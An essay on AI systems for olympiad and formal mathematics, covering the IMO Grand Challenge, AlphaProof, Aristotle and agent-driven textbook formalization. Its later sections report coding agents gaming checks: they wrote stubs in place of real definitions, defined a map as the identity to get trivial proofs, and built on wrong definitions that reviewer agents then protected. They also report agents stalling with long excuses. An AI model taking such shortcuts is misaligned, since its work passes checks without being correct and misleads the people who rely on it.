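The general language models that beat specialized provers could use Lean's tools, so their success without hand-made features did not settle how much of the older machinery a prover still needs. People use "symbolic" for several kinds of machinery. A kernel checks a finished proof. An explicit proof search keeps a record of the open goals and decides which to work on next. Built-in tactics and provers carry out many steps of reasoning at one command. Lean's "simp", for example, uses thousands of stored equations to simplify a goal. A special solver handles a single field, such as plane geometry. A system can have some of these without the others, as GPT-f did. It had a checker and an explicit search but no tactics, because it worked in Metamath, which offers only substitution.

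Urban thought formal checking and proof search were both essential, and he built his systems around first-order provers. Szegedy also relied on both, but hoped to need few built-in algorithms beyond rewriting and simple propositional logic. Paulson used tactics and hammers every day but doubted that any such machinery would supply an insight. None of the three based his case on a system that writes proofs in ordinary language for people to grade.

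### The Grand Challenge of 2019

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours on separate days. The problems need no university mathematics, but most contestants cannot solve the hardest ones. On 7 September 2019 Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, announced a plan to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the IMO. When someone asked about a reward, he promised "glory, awards, AI legend status, 7 digit salaries" (de Moura, 2019, *IMO Grand Challenge*). Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research, one of the founders, did the most to shape the project.

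The IMO Grand Challenge was formal-to-formal. The AI would receive each problem as a Lean statement and return a Lean proof. The organizers proposed these further rules:

- Lean's kernel must be able to check each proof within 10 minutes, about the time a human judge takes, and there is no partial credit.
- The AI has the same time as a contestant, but may use any amount of hardware.
- The AI must be open source, public before the first day of the contest and easy to reproduce, and it may not use the internet.
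- Its points must be enough for a gold medal.

In *F2F*, Selsam replied to Commelin (2019) that he wanted everyone to agree on the scoring in advance, and feared that human judges would lead to arguments afterwards. He also wanted proofs in the spirit of the contest. If an elaborate decision procedure won gold with incomprehensible low-level proofs, he would probably call that a quirk of the test. The limit on checking time was meant to discourage such proofs.

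Many olympiad problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, for instance "find all whole numbers n with property P", and a year after the announcement, Lean users still had no satisfactory way to state them. Including the answer in the Lean statement gives away part of the solution. If the statement omits the answer, it needs a rule about which answers are acceptable, because "the set of all n with property P" is correct but useless.

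Answering Rute (2019), in *AI*, Selsam wrote that it wasn't "at all clear which if any of the existing paradigms of AI" could win, and gave this as one reason why the challenge was worthwhile. In September 2020 de Moura said in Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* that Lean would probably get a zero that year. Buzzard, who had won gold in 1987 and sat on the challenge's committee, told Quanta about Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which begins by multiplying the known primes and adding 1. "You cannot get computers to get that idea," he said. ENIGMA had found the closely related n! + 1 five months earlier, with help from the Mizar library.

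### Strategies written by people, choices made by a network

Selsam's own plan used every kind of machinery on the list. *The IMO Grand Challenge* (Selsam, 2020), a set of slides for a talk, proposed formalizing old olympiad problems and then compressing their proofs into "very high level tactics", the strategies that coaches teach, such as trying small cases or looking for an invariant. Neural networks would guide the search through the choices these strategies left open, and the search would use a great deal of computing power.

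One of his examples is an inequality from a junior olympiad of 2002. For positive a, b and c, show that

$$2\Big(\sum a\Big)^2\Big(\sum \frac{1}{a(a+b)}\Big)\ \ge\ 27,$$

where each sum has three terms, obtained by replacing a with b, b with c and c with a. Since 2(a + b + c) = (a + b) + (b + c) + (c + a), the left side equals

$$\Big(\sum (a+b)\Big)\Big(\sum a\Big)\Big(\sum \frac{1}{a(a+b)}\Big).$$

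Hölder's inequality gives a lower bound for such a product. To find it, one multiplies the matching terms of the three sums, takes the cube root of each result, adds these roots and cubes the total. Here the matching terms multiply to 1, so the bound is (1 + 1 + 1)³ = 27.

A person can write the strategy behind this proof in four lines: choose one of a dozen standard inequalities, rewrite the left side of the goal to match that of the inequality, apply it, and finish. The hard parts are choosing the inequality and rewriting the goal, and Selsam wanted a network to learn both. He thought deep learning had so far failed to advance automated reasoning because researchers had made it search among steps that were too small, had modelled the task wrongly and had too little data. Mario Carneiro made a similar point about small steps in the thread *Reading list/sample AI* (Hendrix, 2019). He wrote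 that proofs of interesting theorems tend to take at least 20 such steps, which overwhelms a search even if each step offers very few choices.

Geometry was to have a solver of its own. Han (2020), in *Building geometry solvers for the IMO Grand Challenge*, describes a summer spent on one with Selsam. Their first version worked backwards from the goal and quickly got lost. To prove that four points lie on a circle, it could look for other points on the same circle, and a diagram with n points then adds

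$$\binom{n}{3}$$

branches, or 220 for a diagram with 12 points. Han and Selsam reduced the search in two ways. They had the program treat a line or a circle as a single object, so that two lines merge as soon as they share two points and two circles merge when they share three. They also had it draw the diagram, since nobody would try to prove that points lie on a circle when the picture plainly shows otherwise. Han reckoned that even a superhuman geometry solver would be a quarter of a solution to the whole challenge.

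### Selsam on proofs in ordinary language

In the alternative, informal-to-informal approach, the AI reads the problem as the contestants do and writes its proof in prose. In *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge* (May 2021), Rute said that a team that "miraculously" succeeded this way would make the cover of *Nature* or *Science*. Selsam agreed that it would be "absolutely amazing" and bet that the committee would then accept the challenge as won. He added that all the approaches proposed so far depended heavily on tactics. When a later version of GPT-f used the tactic "simp" in a Lean proof, it relied on thousands of lines of code and some ten thousand facts that people had marked for it to use.

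In January 2023, in the thread *Current status?* (Lacker, 2020), Rute attributed a stronger version of this view to Selsam. Rute wrote that Selsam had left the informal version out of the challenge because he thought it so hard that he had said he would resign if it were achieved. Rute cited the "ML-topia" section of Selsam's blog post. Selsam replied the next day and did not dispute the account. He joked that he had resigned, having found a new job, and said that he now considered formal methods "the underdog".

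He explained that no breakthrough had changed his mind. The current models were just bigger versions of the ones that couldn't produce coherent sentences a few years earlier. Formal methods, he said, still required a lot of hard work from people who had little incentive to do it, while informal methods would improve as a side effect of scaling. He agreed that the models of the day were nowhere near good enough. Six months later, a marker at the 2023 olympiad gave ChatGPT the first problem, and it produced nonsense without even guessing the answer.

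### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind made the first serious attempt at a medal, in July 2024, with two systems. AlphaProof worked in Lean on algebra and number theory, and AlphaGeometry 2 did the geometry. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a pretrained language model joined to the algorithm of AlphaZero. Its training went as follows:

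1. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean statements.
2. For each statement, AlphaProof tried to find a proof or a disproof by searching over possible steps in Lean.
3. Whenever Lean accepted one, AlphaProof trained on it and went on to harder problems.

As with DeepSeek-Prover, mistranslated statements were not wasted. The training went on for weeks before the contest, over millions of statements.

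The search has to divide its effort between steps that look good and steps that it has hardly tried. As lemmata, in *AlphaProof and the IMO*, explains, a network estimates how promising each single move is, and a tree search uses these estimates to look further ahead. In AlphaZero, the program in state s takes the action a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

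Q is the average result of trying a, P is the network's initial estimate of how likely a is to be a good move, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s,a) is the number of times the program has tried a there, and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1 and the program has visited a goal nine times, each time trying the same tactic, with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.6. That tactic scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 3/10 = 0.68. An untried tactic with Q = 0 and P = 0.3 scores 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so the program tries it next.

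In a proof, unlike a game, one step may leave several goals that all need proving. *Aristotle* (2025), the Harmonic team's report on a later system of the same name, describes one approach. The search should choose the most promising tactic, because a goal needs only one that succeeds. It should then work on the hardest goal that tactic leaves, because if that goal fails, time spent on the others is wasted. For example, splitting the equivalence in the lemma x = y ⟺ inv x = inv y leaves two implications. The harder one is "if inv x = inv y then x = y", which needs the fact that inv (inv x) = x. GPT-f instead multiplied the estimated chances of proving each goal.

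AlphaProof also kept learning during the contest. It generated variations of the contest problem, tried to prove them, and trained on the successes until it could solve the original. MaLARea did much the same with a set of related Mizar problems, but AlphaProof made up the related problems itself.

### The geometry engine

AlphaGeometry 2 was a different kind of hybrid. Its predecessor, AlphaGeometry, introduced in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, paired a symbolic engine that draws conclusions from a diagram with a language model that guides it. The model learned from millions of computer-generated theorems and proofs, so it needed no human proofs. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 recent olympiad-level problems. AlphaGeometry 2 had a better language model, about ten times as much artificial data, and an engine about a hundred times as fast. It solved 83% of the IMO's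 geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from AlphaGeometry's 53%.

The engine can work out the consequences of the points it has, but many proofs need a point that is not in the problem. The fourth problem of the 2024 olympiad was to prove that two angles, KIL and XPY, add up to 180°. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on the line BI such that AEB is a right angle. This created several pairs of similar triangles, from which the result follows. The program finished the proof 19 seconds after it received the formal statement.

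Harmonic has published an engine of this type, called Yuclid, and *Aristotle* explains how it reasons. One part applies rules such as those for similar triangles. The other treats facts about lengths and angles as linear equations and solves them by Gaussian elimination, the method of subtracting multiples of one equation from another. Some facts become linear only in the right quantities. Two lines AB and CD, for instance, are perpendicular exactly when

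$$AC^2 + BD^2 = AD^2 + BC^2,$$

which is linear in the squares of the lengths. Yuclid therefore keeps a separate table for squared lengths.

With ready-made diagrams and no language model to suggest extra points, Yuclid solves 17 of the same 30 problems and stops on the others when it can derive nothing new. It takes about 0.4 seconds on one processor core. Conventional deduction alone therefore solves more than half of these olympiad problems, and the first AlphaGeometry presumably improved on it mostly by choosing extra points. AlphaGeometry solved 25, but the two systems use different deduction engines, so the difference only roughly measures what the language model contributed.

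### One point short of gold in 2024

Together the two systems solved four of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42. The threshold for gold was 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. Gowers, who had supplied Paulson's test of the 100 composite numbers, marked the solutions with Joseph Myers, the chair of that year's problem selection committee. Gowers said a "non-obvious construction" the program had found was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time.

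The conditions were easier than those for contestants. People first translated the problems into formal language. One solution took minutes, but others took up to three days, while contestants get four and a half hours for each set of three problems. Google DeepMind also credits "informal systems" with helping to determine the final answers, so AlphaProof had help from outside Lean in deciding what to prove.

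### Five systems, two contests

By July 2025 at least four companies had systems that could attempt the next olympiad. A gold medal required 35 points, equivalent to five complete solutions. All four eventually solved five problems but not the sixth.

| System | Result | Form of the proofs | Who or what checked them | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | 28 points | Formal | Gowers and Myers, after machine checking | Human translation; up to three days |
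| Harmonic's Aristotle, 2025 | 5 of 6 problems | Formal | Machine checking, run by Harmonic | Human translation; many large models in parallel |
| ByteDance's Seed-Prover, 2025 | 5 of 6 problems, the last one late | Formal | Machine checking | Three days for its contest score of 30 points |
| OpenAI's experimental model, 2025 | 35 points | Ordinary language | Three former IMO medallists | Two sessions of 4.5 hours; no tools or internet |
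| Google's Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | 35 points | Ordinary language | IMO graders | By Google's account, the contest's time limit |

Harmonic's *Aristotle* credits Seed-Prover with a gold-medal score. But ByteDance itself reports that Seed-Prover had four complete solutions and part of a fifth after three days, worth 30 points and a silver medal, and that it completed the fifth later.

OpenAI's test most closely matched exam conditions. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI as saying that the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and that its method was not specific to mathematics contests. These claims about the model's training and test are OpenAI's own. Scientific American reports that three former medallists graded the proofs, which OpenAI posted online, and that only 26 of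 the 630 contestants scored higher than the model. Google's score of 35 points is better supported because the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed it. He also said that the graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow.

A few weeks before the contest, Myers had set out a stricter procedure for grading an AI, in the same chat archive as the exchange between Barton and Buzzard. Under it, the people who marked the contestants' work on a problem should also mark the AI's prose. If the AI makes many attempts, it should choose which ones to submit, because having a person pick the best of 100 attempts is a different test. Three medallists recruited by a company do not meet the first condition, but the proofs are public, so anyone can check them.

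Formal results were also hard to compare. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, Myers (2025) published Lean versions of the new problems and said that companies would deserve criticism if they failed to agree on a common version. All five problems outside geometry asked for an answer as well as a proof, so the choice of formal statement mattered. Harmonic translated each problem by hand. A language model with programming tools then proposed the answers, and the prover had to prove them.

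### How Aristotle combined prose with Lean

Aristotle's prover is a language model with more than 200 billion parameters that suggests Lean steps, inside a tree search like the one described above. For hard problems it works within a larger loop:

1. A language model writes a proof in ordinary language.
2. It breaks the proof into a series of lemmas, each with a very short proof.
3. It translates the lemmas into Lean and corrects them when Lean reports errors.
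4. The search tries to prove the lemmas, and then the theorem.
5. If the theorem is still open, the model learns which lemmas have proofs, revises the list and starts again.

An informal proof can contain an error and still help. In the fourth problem, which concerned infinite sequences of whole numbers, Aristotle's draft confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point, calling both "decreasing". A human marker could easily have missed this. Lean could not accept the argument as written, but Aristotle kept the main idea and fixed the error while formalizing the proof.

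The first problem shows how far a formal proof may have to depart from the obvious one. People solving it used the fact that a straight line crosses at most two sides of a triangle. This is clear from a picture and tedious to prove in Lean, much like Paulson's remarks about the chessboard. Aristotle avoided the fact altogether and found an algebraic proof about permutations that leave nothing in place. In the fifth problem it introduced the function

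$$f(k) = \frac{k\sqrt{2}}{2k-1},$$

which does not occur in the statement and turned out to be the quantity to follow through the game. That is a modest example of what Paulson had thought software could not begin to do.

Harmonic found that prose helped the Lean search as well as the planning. The prover can add comments to the steps it writes. Harmonic forced it to do so early in training, but it later kept commenting because the comments helped it find proofs. Like AlphaProof, Aristotle also retrained on its own attempts at the problem it was solving. Before the olympiad, this retraining had let it solve problems that the original model could not solve with the same amount of search.

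### Taking the parts away

These results do not come from a controlled experiment. The systems differed in size, training and computing time, and two of the companies had strong commercial reasons to present them well. The contest was also a poor way to compare the systems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones that AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Systems of quite different strength can get the same score on such an exam. But one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a component is *necessary*, and the olympiad results provided one for several components.

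OpenAI and Google lost no points for submitting proofs that no kernel had checked, but their proofs were harder to verify. Anyone with a computer can run Harmonic's Lean proofs and then only has to read the statements, while somebody had to read every line of OpenAI's. Harmonic argues that checking a complicated proof in prose can be almost as hard as writing one. That difficulty matters far more for a long proof of something new than for six contest problems with known solutions. Kernels also provided a reliable reward for training AlphaProof and Aristotle. In *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, OpenAI's team describes using general-purpose reinforcement learning instead, so a formal reward was apparently not essential.

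Seed-Prover writes a whole Lean proof and uses Lean's error messages to revise it until Lean accepts it, without searching a tree of goals. It solved as many problems as Aristotle, which searches one step at a time, and Harmonic notes that the two approaches had traded the lead on other tests for two years. Dropping the tree therefore caused no measurable loss in performance. Revising a proof 50 times is still a search in the loose sense, but the model does it in text, without a separate program to track the goals. This result counts against the stricter reading of Urban's position, that the deductive half of a system must search for proofs as well as check them.

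The same method has since worked on university problems. ByteDance reports that its *Seed-Prover 1.5*, which learned by using Lean as a tool, solved 11 of the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition with formal proofs within nine hours, whereas contestants get six. It also reports a score of 88% on a collection of older Putnam problems. These company figures are far above what the first Goedel-Prover achieved on Putnam problems at the start of 2025.

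**Tactics and built-in provers.** Nobody seems to have tested a strong Lean prover with "simp" and its relatives forbidden. Aristotle relied on such tactics. It first proved one bound in the fifth problem by calculus, then replaced this with a more direct proof using "nlinarith", a tactic that proves inequalities automatically. The best evidence of what a formal prover would lose without them comes from GPT-f, which struggled with long additions because Metamath has no built-in arithmetic. Szegedy's hope of doing without such algorithms has therefore come true only for proofs in prose, where a writer can state that an inequality holds and a reader can see that it does. Selsam's 2021 remark still applies to the formal systems.

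His plan to have people write the strategies has fared worse. AlphaProof and Aristotle had no human-written library of olympiad tricks. Aristotle's language model drafts the overall argument, a skill it learned from text.

Google DeepMind's geometry solver earned seven points at the 2024 olympiad, and without it the company would have had 21, a bronze-medal score. In 2025 both Aristotle and Seed-Prover used separate geometry systems, and Aristotle would have scored 28 without one, well short of gold. OpenAI's model solved that year's geometry problem without any tools. So formal systems needed a separate geometry engine, at least up to 2025, probably as much because of Lean as because of geometry itself. Selsam had complained in 2021 that Lean users were still a long way from being able even to state geometry problems. One geometry problem a year is weak evidence, though, and a solver that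 finishes in seconds is useful even if a large model could eventually do without it.

### Whether anyone met the challenge

No system at the 2024 or 2025 olympiad met the rules of the Grand Challenge. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 missed gold by a point and took too long. Aristotle solved enough problems in the required form, and the rules allowed humans to translate the problems into that form, but Harmonic had not open-sourced the system before the contest. Harmonic published the proofs and the geometry engine, and by September was taking registrations for early access to the rest. In 2025, the OpenAI and Google systems kept to the contest's time limits but used neither Lean nor open models. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the IMO had offered the company Lean versions of the problems, which it declined because it wasn't planning to use Lean.

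Lean users discussed this as soon as Google announced its score, in the thread *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025). One of them suggested relaxing the rules, arguing that they were meant to ensure independent verification, which the IMO had now provided. Kunvar Thaman objected that nobody could waive agreed criteria after the event. Buzzard said that he wanted to promote proof assistants and open source methods, and that the intent of the challenge "was absolutely to demand" both.

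Selsam had taken a different view in 2021. He bet that the committee would accept a win in ordinary language, and said that the open-source rule might prove unworkable if the winner was some organization's only billion-dollar model. He also agreed with Rute that the central question was whether a computer could get a gold medal and what that would take. That question was answered in July 2025, when a very large language model reached the gold-medal standard without Lean, but no system met the challenge's rules in either year. The committee is unlikely to rule on this, since Buzzard said in January 2023 that as far as he knew the challenge was no longer active.

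## Whether informal mathematics can be formalized at scale

People had to translate olympiad problems into Lean before AlphaProof and Aristotle could start on them. A textbook has hundreds of theorems and definitions, most of which depend on earlier ones, and translating them by hand is slow, which has kept formal libraries small. In a 2014 talk in Paris, Urban bet that within 25 years machines would parse "50% of the toplevel statements in LaTeX-written Msc-level math curriculum textbooks", and do so "automatically and with correct formal semantics". (LaTeX is the typesetting language most mathematicians use.) On the 2022 slide that records the bet, Urban added that this "may be faster than I expected".

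The bet's deadline is 2039. It requires less than his 2013 claim that machines could learn to read most textbooks, because only half of the definitions and theorems must be translated, and none of the proofs. But the translations must preserve the author's meaning, which no proof checker can confirm.

### Translation before large language models

Urban's group first tried grammars. Around 2015 Kaliszyk, Urban and Vyskočil trained one on Flyspeck that gave each rule for combining symbols a probability. The program ranked the possible readings of a sentence by

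$$P(\text{reading}) = \prod_{r} P(r),$$

where r runs over the rules that the reading uses. For about 22,000 Flyspeck sentences, the correct reading was among the best 20 in 39.4% of cases. None of these sentences came from a textbook. The researchers had made them by stripping brackets and types from formal statements, so the program only had to restore what was missing.

In 2018 the group switched to neural networks designed for translating between natural languages. They trained the networks on about a million pairs of LaTeX and Mizar sentences, using software to generate the LaTeX from the Mizar. The best network reproduced the Mizar sentence exactly in 65.7% of about 105,000 test cases. More than half of the test sentences also appeared in the training data, and on the rest its accuracy was 47.8%.

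Urban shows how a network's translation of one statement into Mizar changed during training. The network produced well-formed Mizar well before it produced a correct translation. The original statement was that if two sequences converge, the limit of their sum is the sum of their limits. An early version of the network translated this as the claim that a sequence with limit 0 equals itself, which is true of any sequence and unrelated to the original. A later version produced the false claim that if one sequence converges, the sum of two other sequences converges too. The last version's translation had the right meaning and differed from the reference only in the names of the sequences, so a test for exact matches would still have counted it as an error.

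In 2022, Wu, Jiang and colleagues used general language models instead of training a translator. They gave the models a few competition problems with their Isabelle versions, followed by a new problem, and let them continue the text. The models translated 25.3% of the problems perfectly, as mentioned earlier. They often missed the library's name for a familiar idea, failing to match "the greatest possible value" with Isabelle's function for a maximum, or n! with its function for factorials. Their score was lower than that of the 2018 networks, but these problems were in real English, and the models were given a handful of example pairs instead of a million.

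### One topology textbook, two proof assistants

Formalizing a book is much harder than formalizing single statements. Urban occasionally asked ChatGPT to formalize a four-page paper on a Ramsey number, and found that it couldn't sustain longer work. In late 2025 his colleague Zar Goertzel finished formalizing the same paper in Lean with Claude Code, in about 13,000 lines. Reports of such progress led Urban to try formalizing a textbook, James Munkres's *Topology*.

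Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, describes a very simple arrangement:

1. A coding agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run commands, reads the LaTeX source of the book, a basic formal library and a file of working rules.
2. It writes definitions, theorems and proofs, and marks any missing proof with a placeholder.
3. It runs the proof checker and corrects whatever the checker rejects.
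4. When nothing on the screen has changed for 60 seconds, a script sends the agent the same prompt again.

Urban estimates that the script sent that prompt 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks around New Year 2026. In that time, the agent wrote about 130,000 of the project's 160,000 lines and finished some of the best-known theorems in the book. Urban's share of the subscription for the two weeks was about $100. That price may not last, because a tool that estimates the cost of the same usage showed totals of more than $2,500. The project used Megalodon, a proof assistant with very few users, so the model can't have seen much of it in training.

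The Megalodon version covered a large part of the book but not all of it. Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, including Urban, then formalized all 39 sections on general topology in Isabelle (*Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL*, 2026). Before writing proofs, their agent had to write an outline in which every step ended in "sorry", Isabelle's placeholder for a missing proof, and check that the outline made sense. Sledgehammer then tried to prove all the steps in one pass. When it failed on a step, the agent split that step into smaller ones and tried again. In 24 active days this produced proofs of all 156 theorems, lemmas and corollaries in the source, along with 611 helper lemmas.

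Urban's group had spent years improving hammers, and in this project the hammer did much of the detailed proving. Megalodon also has a hammer, but it can't choose premises from a library or rebuild a proof inside the proof assistant, and Urban got little use out of it. The Tietze extension theorem, which extends a continuous function from a closed part of a space to the whole, took 10,369 lines in Megalodon and 324 in Isabelle (3,597 with the supporting material). Isabelle's much larger library explains part of the difference.

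### From textbooks to Fermat's Last Theorem

Munkres is a well-known book, and people had formalized parts of its subject before. For a harder test, *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) used a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics with more than 500 pages, most of whose content was not in Lean's library. The researchers divided the work among instances of Claude, as a software company would among its staff, and denied them internet access to prevent copying. Some agents drafted the statements of a chapter, others filled in proofs, and others handled problems that affected several files. Two reviewer agents had to approve each change, one for its mathematics and one for its code.

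The run took a week and produced proofs for all 340 definitions and theorems the team had targeted. It cost roughly $100,000, or $300 per target. About half of the input went into runs that the system aborted, many of them because of slow file access and other early technical problems. Gloeckle and colleagues think the same models could do the work for a tenth to a third of the price.

In *M2F*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a comparable project on 479 pages of real and convex analysis. Lean's library already covered much of that material. Gloeckle and colleagues add that the method required a person to review every theorem statement.

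Research proofs are difficult to formalize for a different reason, because they cite results that no library contains. The startup Math, Inc. built an agent called Gauss to formalize such proofs. In September 2025 it completed a formalization of the strong prime number theorem, which estimates the number of primes below a given number and bounds the error. Math, Inc. says experts provided scaffolding and reviewed key lemmas.

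Gauss then worked on sphere packing. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska found the densest way to pack equal balls in eight dimensions, and in 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan began a Lean formalization. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, credit Gauss with the final stages. Their team had already written a detailed plan and much of the code, and expected to need another six months. According to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, Gauss finished in five days. Gauss had no human plan for the related theorem in 24 dimensions. Auguste Poiroux told Scientific American that "we only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else", although Math, Inc. (2026) notes that Gauss also searched the literature by itself.

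The largest project so far is the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Kevin Buzzard had been leading as a community effort since 2024. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that dozens of Claude agents had completed their own formalization in 11 days. Buzzard confirmed this in a post on his blog, Xena's *FLT* (2026), and conceded in its title that Anthropic had finished first. The agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument instead of the more modern proof that Buzzard was formalizing. They had to formalize large parts of modern number theory that nobody had put into Lean before.

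| Project | Source | Result | Time | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Inc., 2025 | Strong prime number theorem | About 25,000 lines | A few weeks | Scaffolding and review of key lemmas |
| Urban, 2026 | Much of Munkres's *Topology* | 160,000 lines | Six weeks | Rules, occasional instructions |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 479 pages of analysis | 153,853 lines | Three weeks | Review of theorem statements |
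| Math, Inc., 2026 | Sphere packing | Growth from 70,000 to about 200,000 lines | Five days, then two weeks | A plan and earlier code for dimension 8; the paper for dimension 24 |
| Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026 | 500 pages of combinatorics | 130,000 lines | One week | Changes to the system, spot checks |
| Bryant and colleagues, 2026 | All 39 sections of Munkres's general topology | 85,472 lines | 24 active days | Rules, some direction, no code |
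| Anthropic, 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | 11 days | Occasional high-level instructions |

Line counts are a poor measure of achievement. The Fermat proof is more than five times the size of Lean's main library, but its total includes boilerplate and leftovers from failed attempts, and the longer version of Tietze's theorem is not the better one. The last column matters more for Urban's bet. In 2025 experts still supplied strategies and lemmas, but a year later the instructions for Fermat's Last Theorem were on the level of telling the agents which big theorem to finish soon. However, the reports of how much people helped come from the developers, and outsiders can't check them nearly as easily as the proofs.

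### Szegedy's four ways to fail

In his 2019 draft, Szegedy listed four ways in which a system for translating mathematics might fail. The translator might be too weak at the start to improve itself. It might train on its own mistakes and get steadily worse. It might get stuck producing incorrect statements that no prover could verify. Or it might work well in one field but never extend to another.

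Before 2020, researchers had to build up a translator from a small dictionary, and this weak start held their systems back. It stopped being a problem once general language models learned to write formal languages from their ordinary training text. The Megalodon project suggests that a model doesn't need much text in the particular language, as long as it has a library to read and a checker to correct it. Szegedy's idea of giving informal and formal mathematics similar vectors is still used, in a more limited role. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system, ProofBridge, that places both kinds of proof in one space to find formal examples for a language model to imitate. The model still writes the formulas itself, which Szegedy had wanted to avoid.

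The textbook projects use finished models and don't retrain them on the results, so bad training data can't make them fail in quite the way Szegedy feared. But their agents keep reading and extending the same files, so a mistake in those files can spread. Urban noticed that his agent sometimes wrote a stub or a special case instead of the general definition. He considered this dangerous because the agent has a limited memory and may later mistake the shortcut for the real definition. Something close to Szegedy's scenario happened in the combinatorics project, which had two wrong definitions of the same map. Agents proved lemmas from them, and reviewers that were told to protect existing code then made the definitions harder to replace.

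Provers that retrain on their own proofs, such as DeepSeek-Prover, have coped with bad translations better than Szegedy expected, because a prover can still learn from a valid proof of a mistranslated statement. A translator trained on the same example would learn to mistranslate.

Getting stuck was common, but so far it has been temporary. The textbook's proof of Tietze's theorem adds up an infinite series of functions and relies on facts about uniform convergence that the book doesn't supply. The theory behind those facts uses complete metric spaces, which Munkres defines only eight sections later. Urban's agent tried to obey its rules about the order of work, so it wrote out the first twelve terms of the series one by one instead of fetching the missing theory. In almost four hours the proof grew from 865 lines to 5,408, and nearly all of the added lines were useless. The agent then realized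 it had to move the theory earlier, and it finished the proof after about 20 hours in all. Szegedy had warned that a text may depend on something many pages away. This proof needed some material from later in the book and some that was not in the book at all.

Gloeckle and colleagues saw agents get stuck in other ways. Some wrote long explanations of why their work had to wait for somebody else's, and the team called these agents "LLM bureaucrats". Others set out to prove a difficult formula for counting domino tilings that the book only mentions in passing. The team repeatedly stopped the run, had separate agents investigate what was blocking each remaining theorem, and restarted it with the answers. Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem also failed, because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of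 which theorems depend on which and describes each one in ordinary language. In each of these cases, reorganizing the work was enough.

Szegedy's fear about crossing between fields has found the least support. The projects cover topology, analysis, combinatorics and number theory, and *Beyond the Library* mentions another system for quantum computing. Buzzard pointed out that the Fermat proof alone draws on algebra, harmonic analysis, geometry and number theory. But the teams chose their own material. Gloeckle and colleagues picked a book with complete proofs and few outside dependencies, all of it within reach of Lean's existing library. They argue that such books should be formalized first, which may be right, but their success doesn't show how the system would do on a book chosen at random. Differences in style may be a bigger obstacle than differences in field. The agents in Gloeckle's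 project had the most trouble where the book's author explained an algorithm with drawings and examples, and Paulson skipped the half of his Ramsey theorem that depended on a diagram.

### A correct proof about the wrong map

The combinatorics project had the most trouble with a map called the Bender–Knuth involution. A small case shows how a formal statement can pass every check and still describe something other than the intended mathematics.

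The book studies tableaux, which are arrangements of boxes filled with whole numbers. The numbers may not decrease along a row and must increase down each column. Take a single row of three boxes and allow only the numbers 1 and 2. There are four tableaux: 111, 112, 122 and 222. Writing one factor $x_1$ for every 1 and one factor $x_2$ for every 2, and adding up, gives the Schur polynomial

$$x_1^3 + x_1^2x_2 + x_1x_2^2 + x_2^3.$$

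It stays the same when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are swapped. To prove this in general, the book pairs each tableau with one that has the numbers of 1s and 2s swapped. Here 111 goes with 222 and 112 with 122. The Bender–Knuth involution is the map that takes each tableau to its partner.

In one row, the map works by correcting the imbalance. If there are more 1s than 2s, it changes the surplus 1s furthest to the right into 2s. If there are more 2s, it changes the surplus 2s furthest to the left into 1s. So 122, which has one 2 too many, becomes 112. (With several rows, the map first sets aside every 1 that has a 2 directly below it, along with that 2.)

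One of the two faulty Lean definitions took the surplus 2s from the right instead of the left. It turns 122 into 121, which is not a tableau at all, because the numbers decrease at the end. Now consider three statements about the map:

| Statement | Correct map | Faulty map |
|---|---|---|
| It exchanges the number of 1s and the number of 2s | True | True |
| Applying it twice to 122 gives back 122 | True | True |
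| It turns every tableau into a tableau | True | False |

An agent could prove the first two for the faulty map, and Lean would accept both proofs. Somebody reading only the theorem, with its familiar name and claim, would see nothing wrong, because the error is in a definition elsewhere. That error changes the meaning of every theorem that uses the definition.

The third statement exposes the mistake, which is roughly how the project found it. Gloeckle and colleagues report that agents supplied proofs wherever the broken definitions allowed it. When a lemma was false, the agents left comments and gave counterexamples, but none traced the problem to its source. The other definition mistakenly ignored the rule about setting numbers aside. Lean and the reviewing agents had accepted both definitions.

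Proving theorems therefore tests a definition only if the wrong definition would make at least one of those theorems false. Early in the same project, some agents took a cruder shortcut and defined a complicated map as the identity, which leaves everything unchanged. If the map is supposed to be an involution, the theorem that applying it twice changes nothing then has a one-line proof, even though the definition is wrong.

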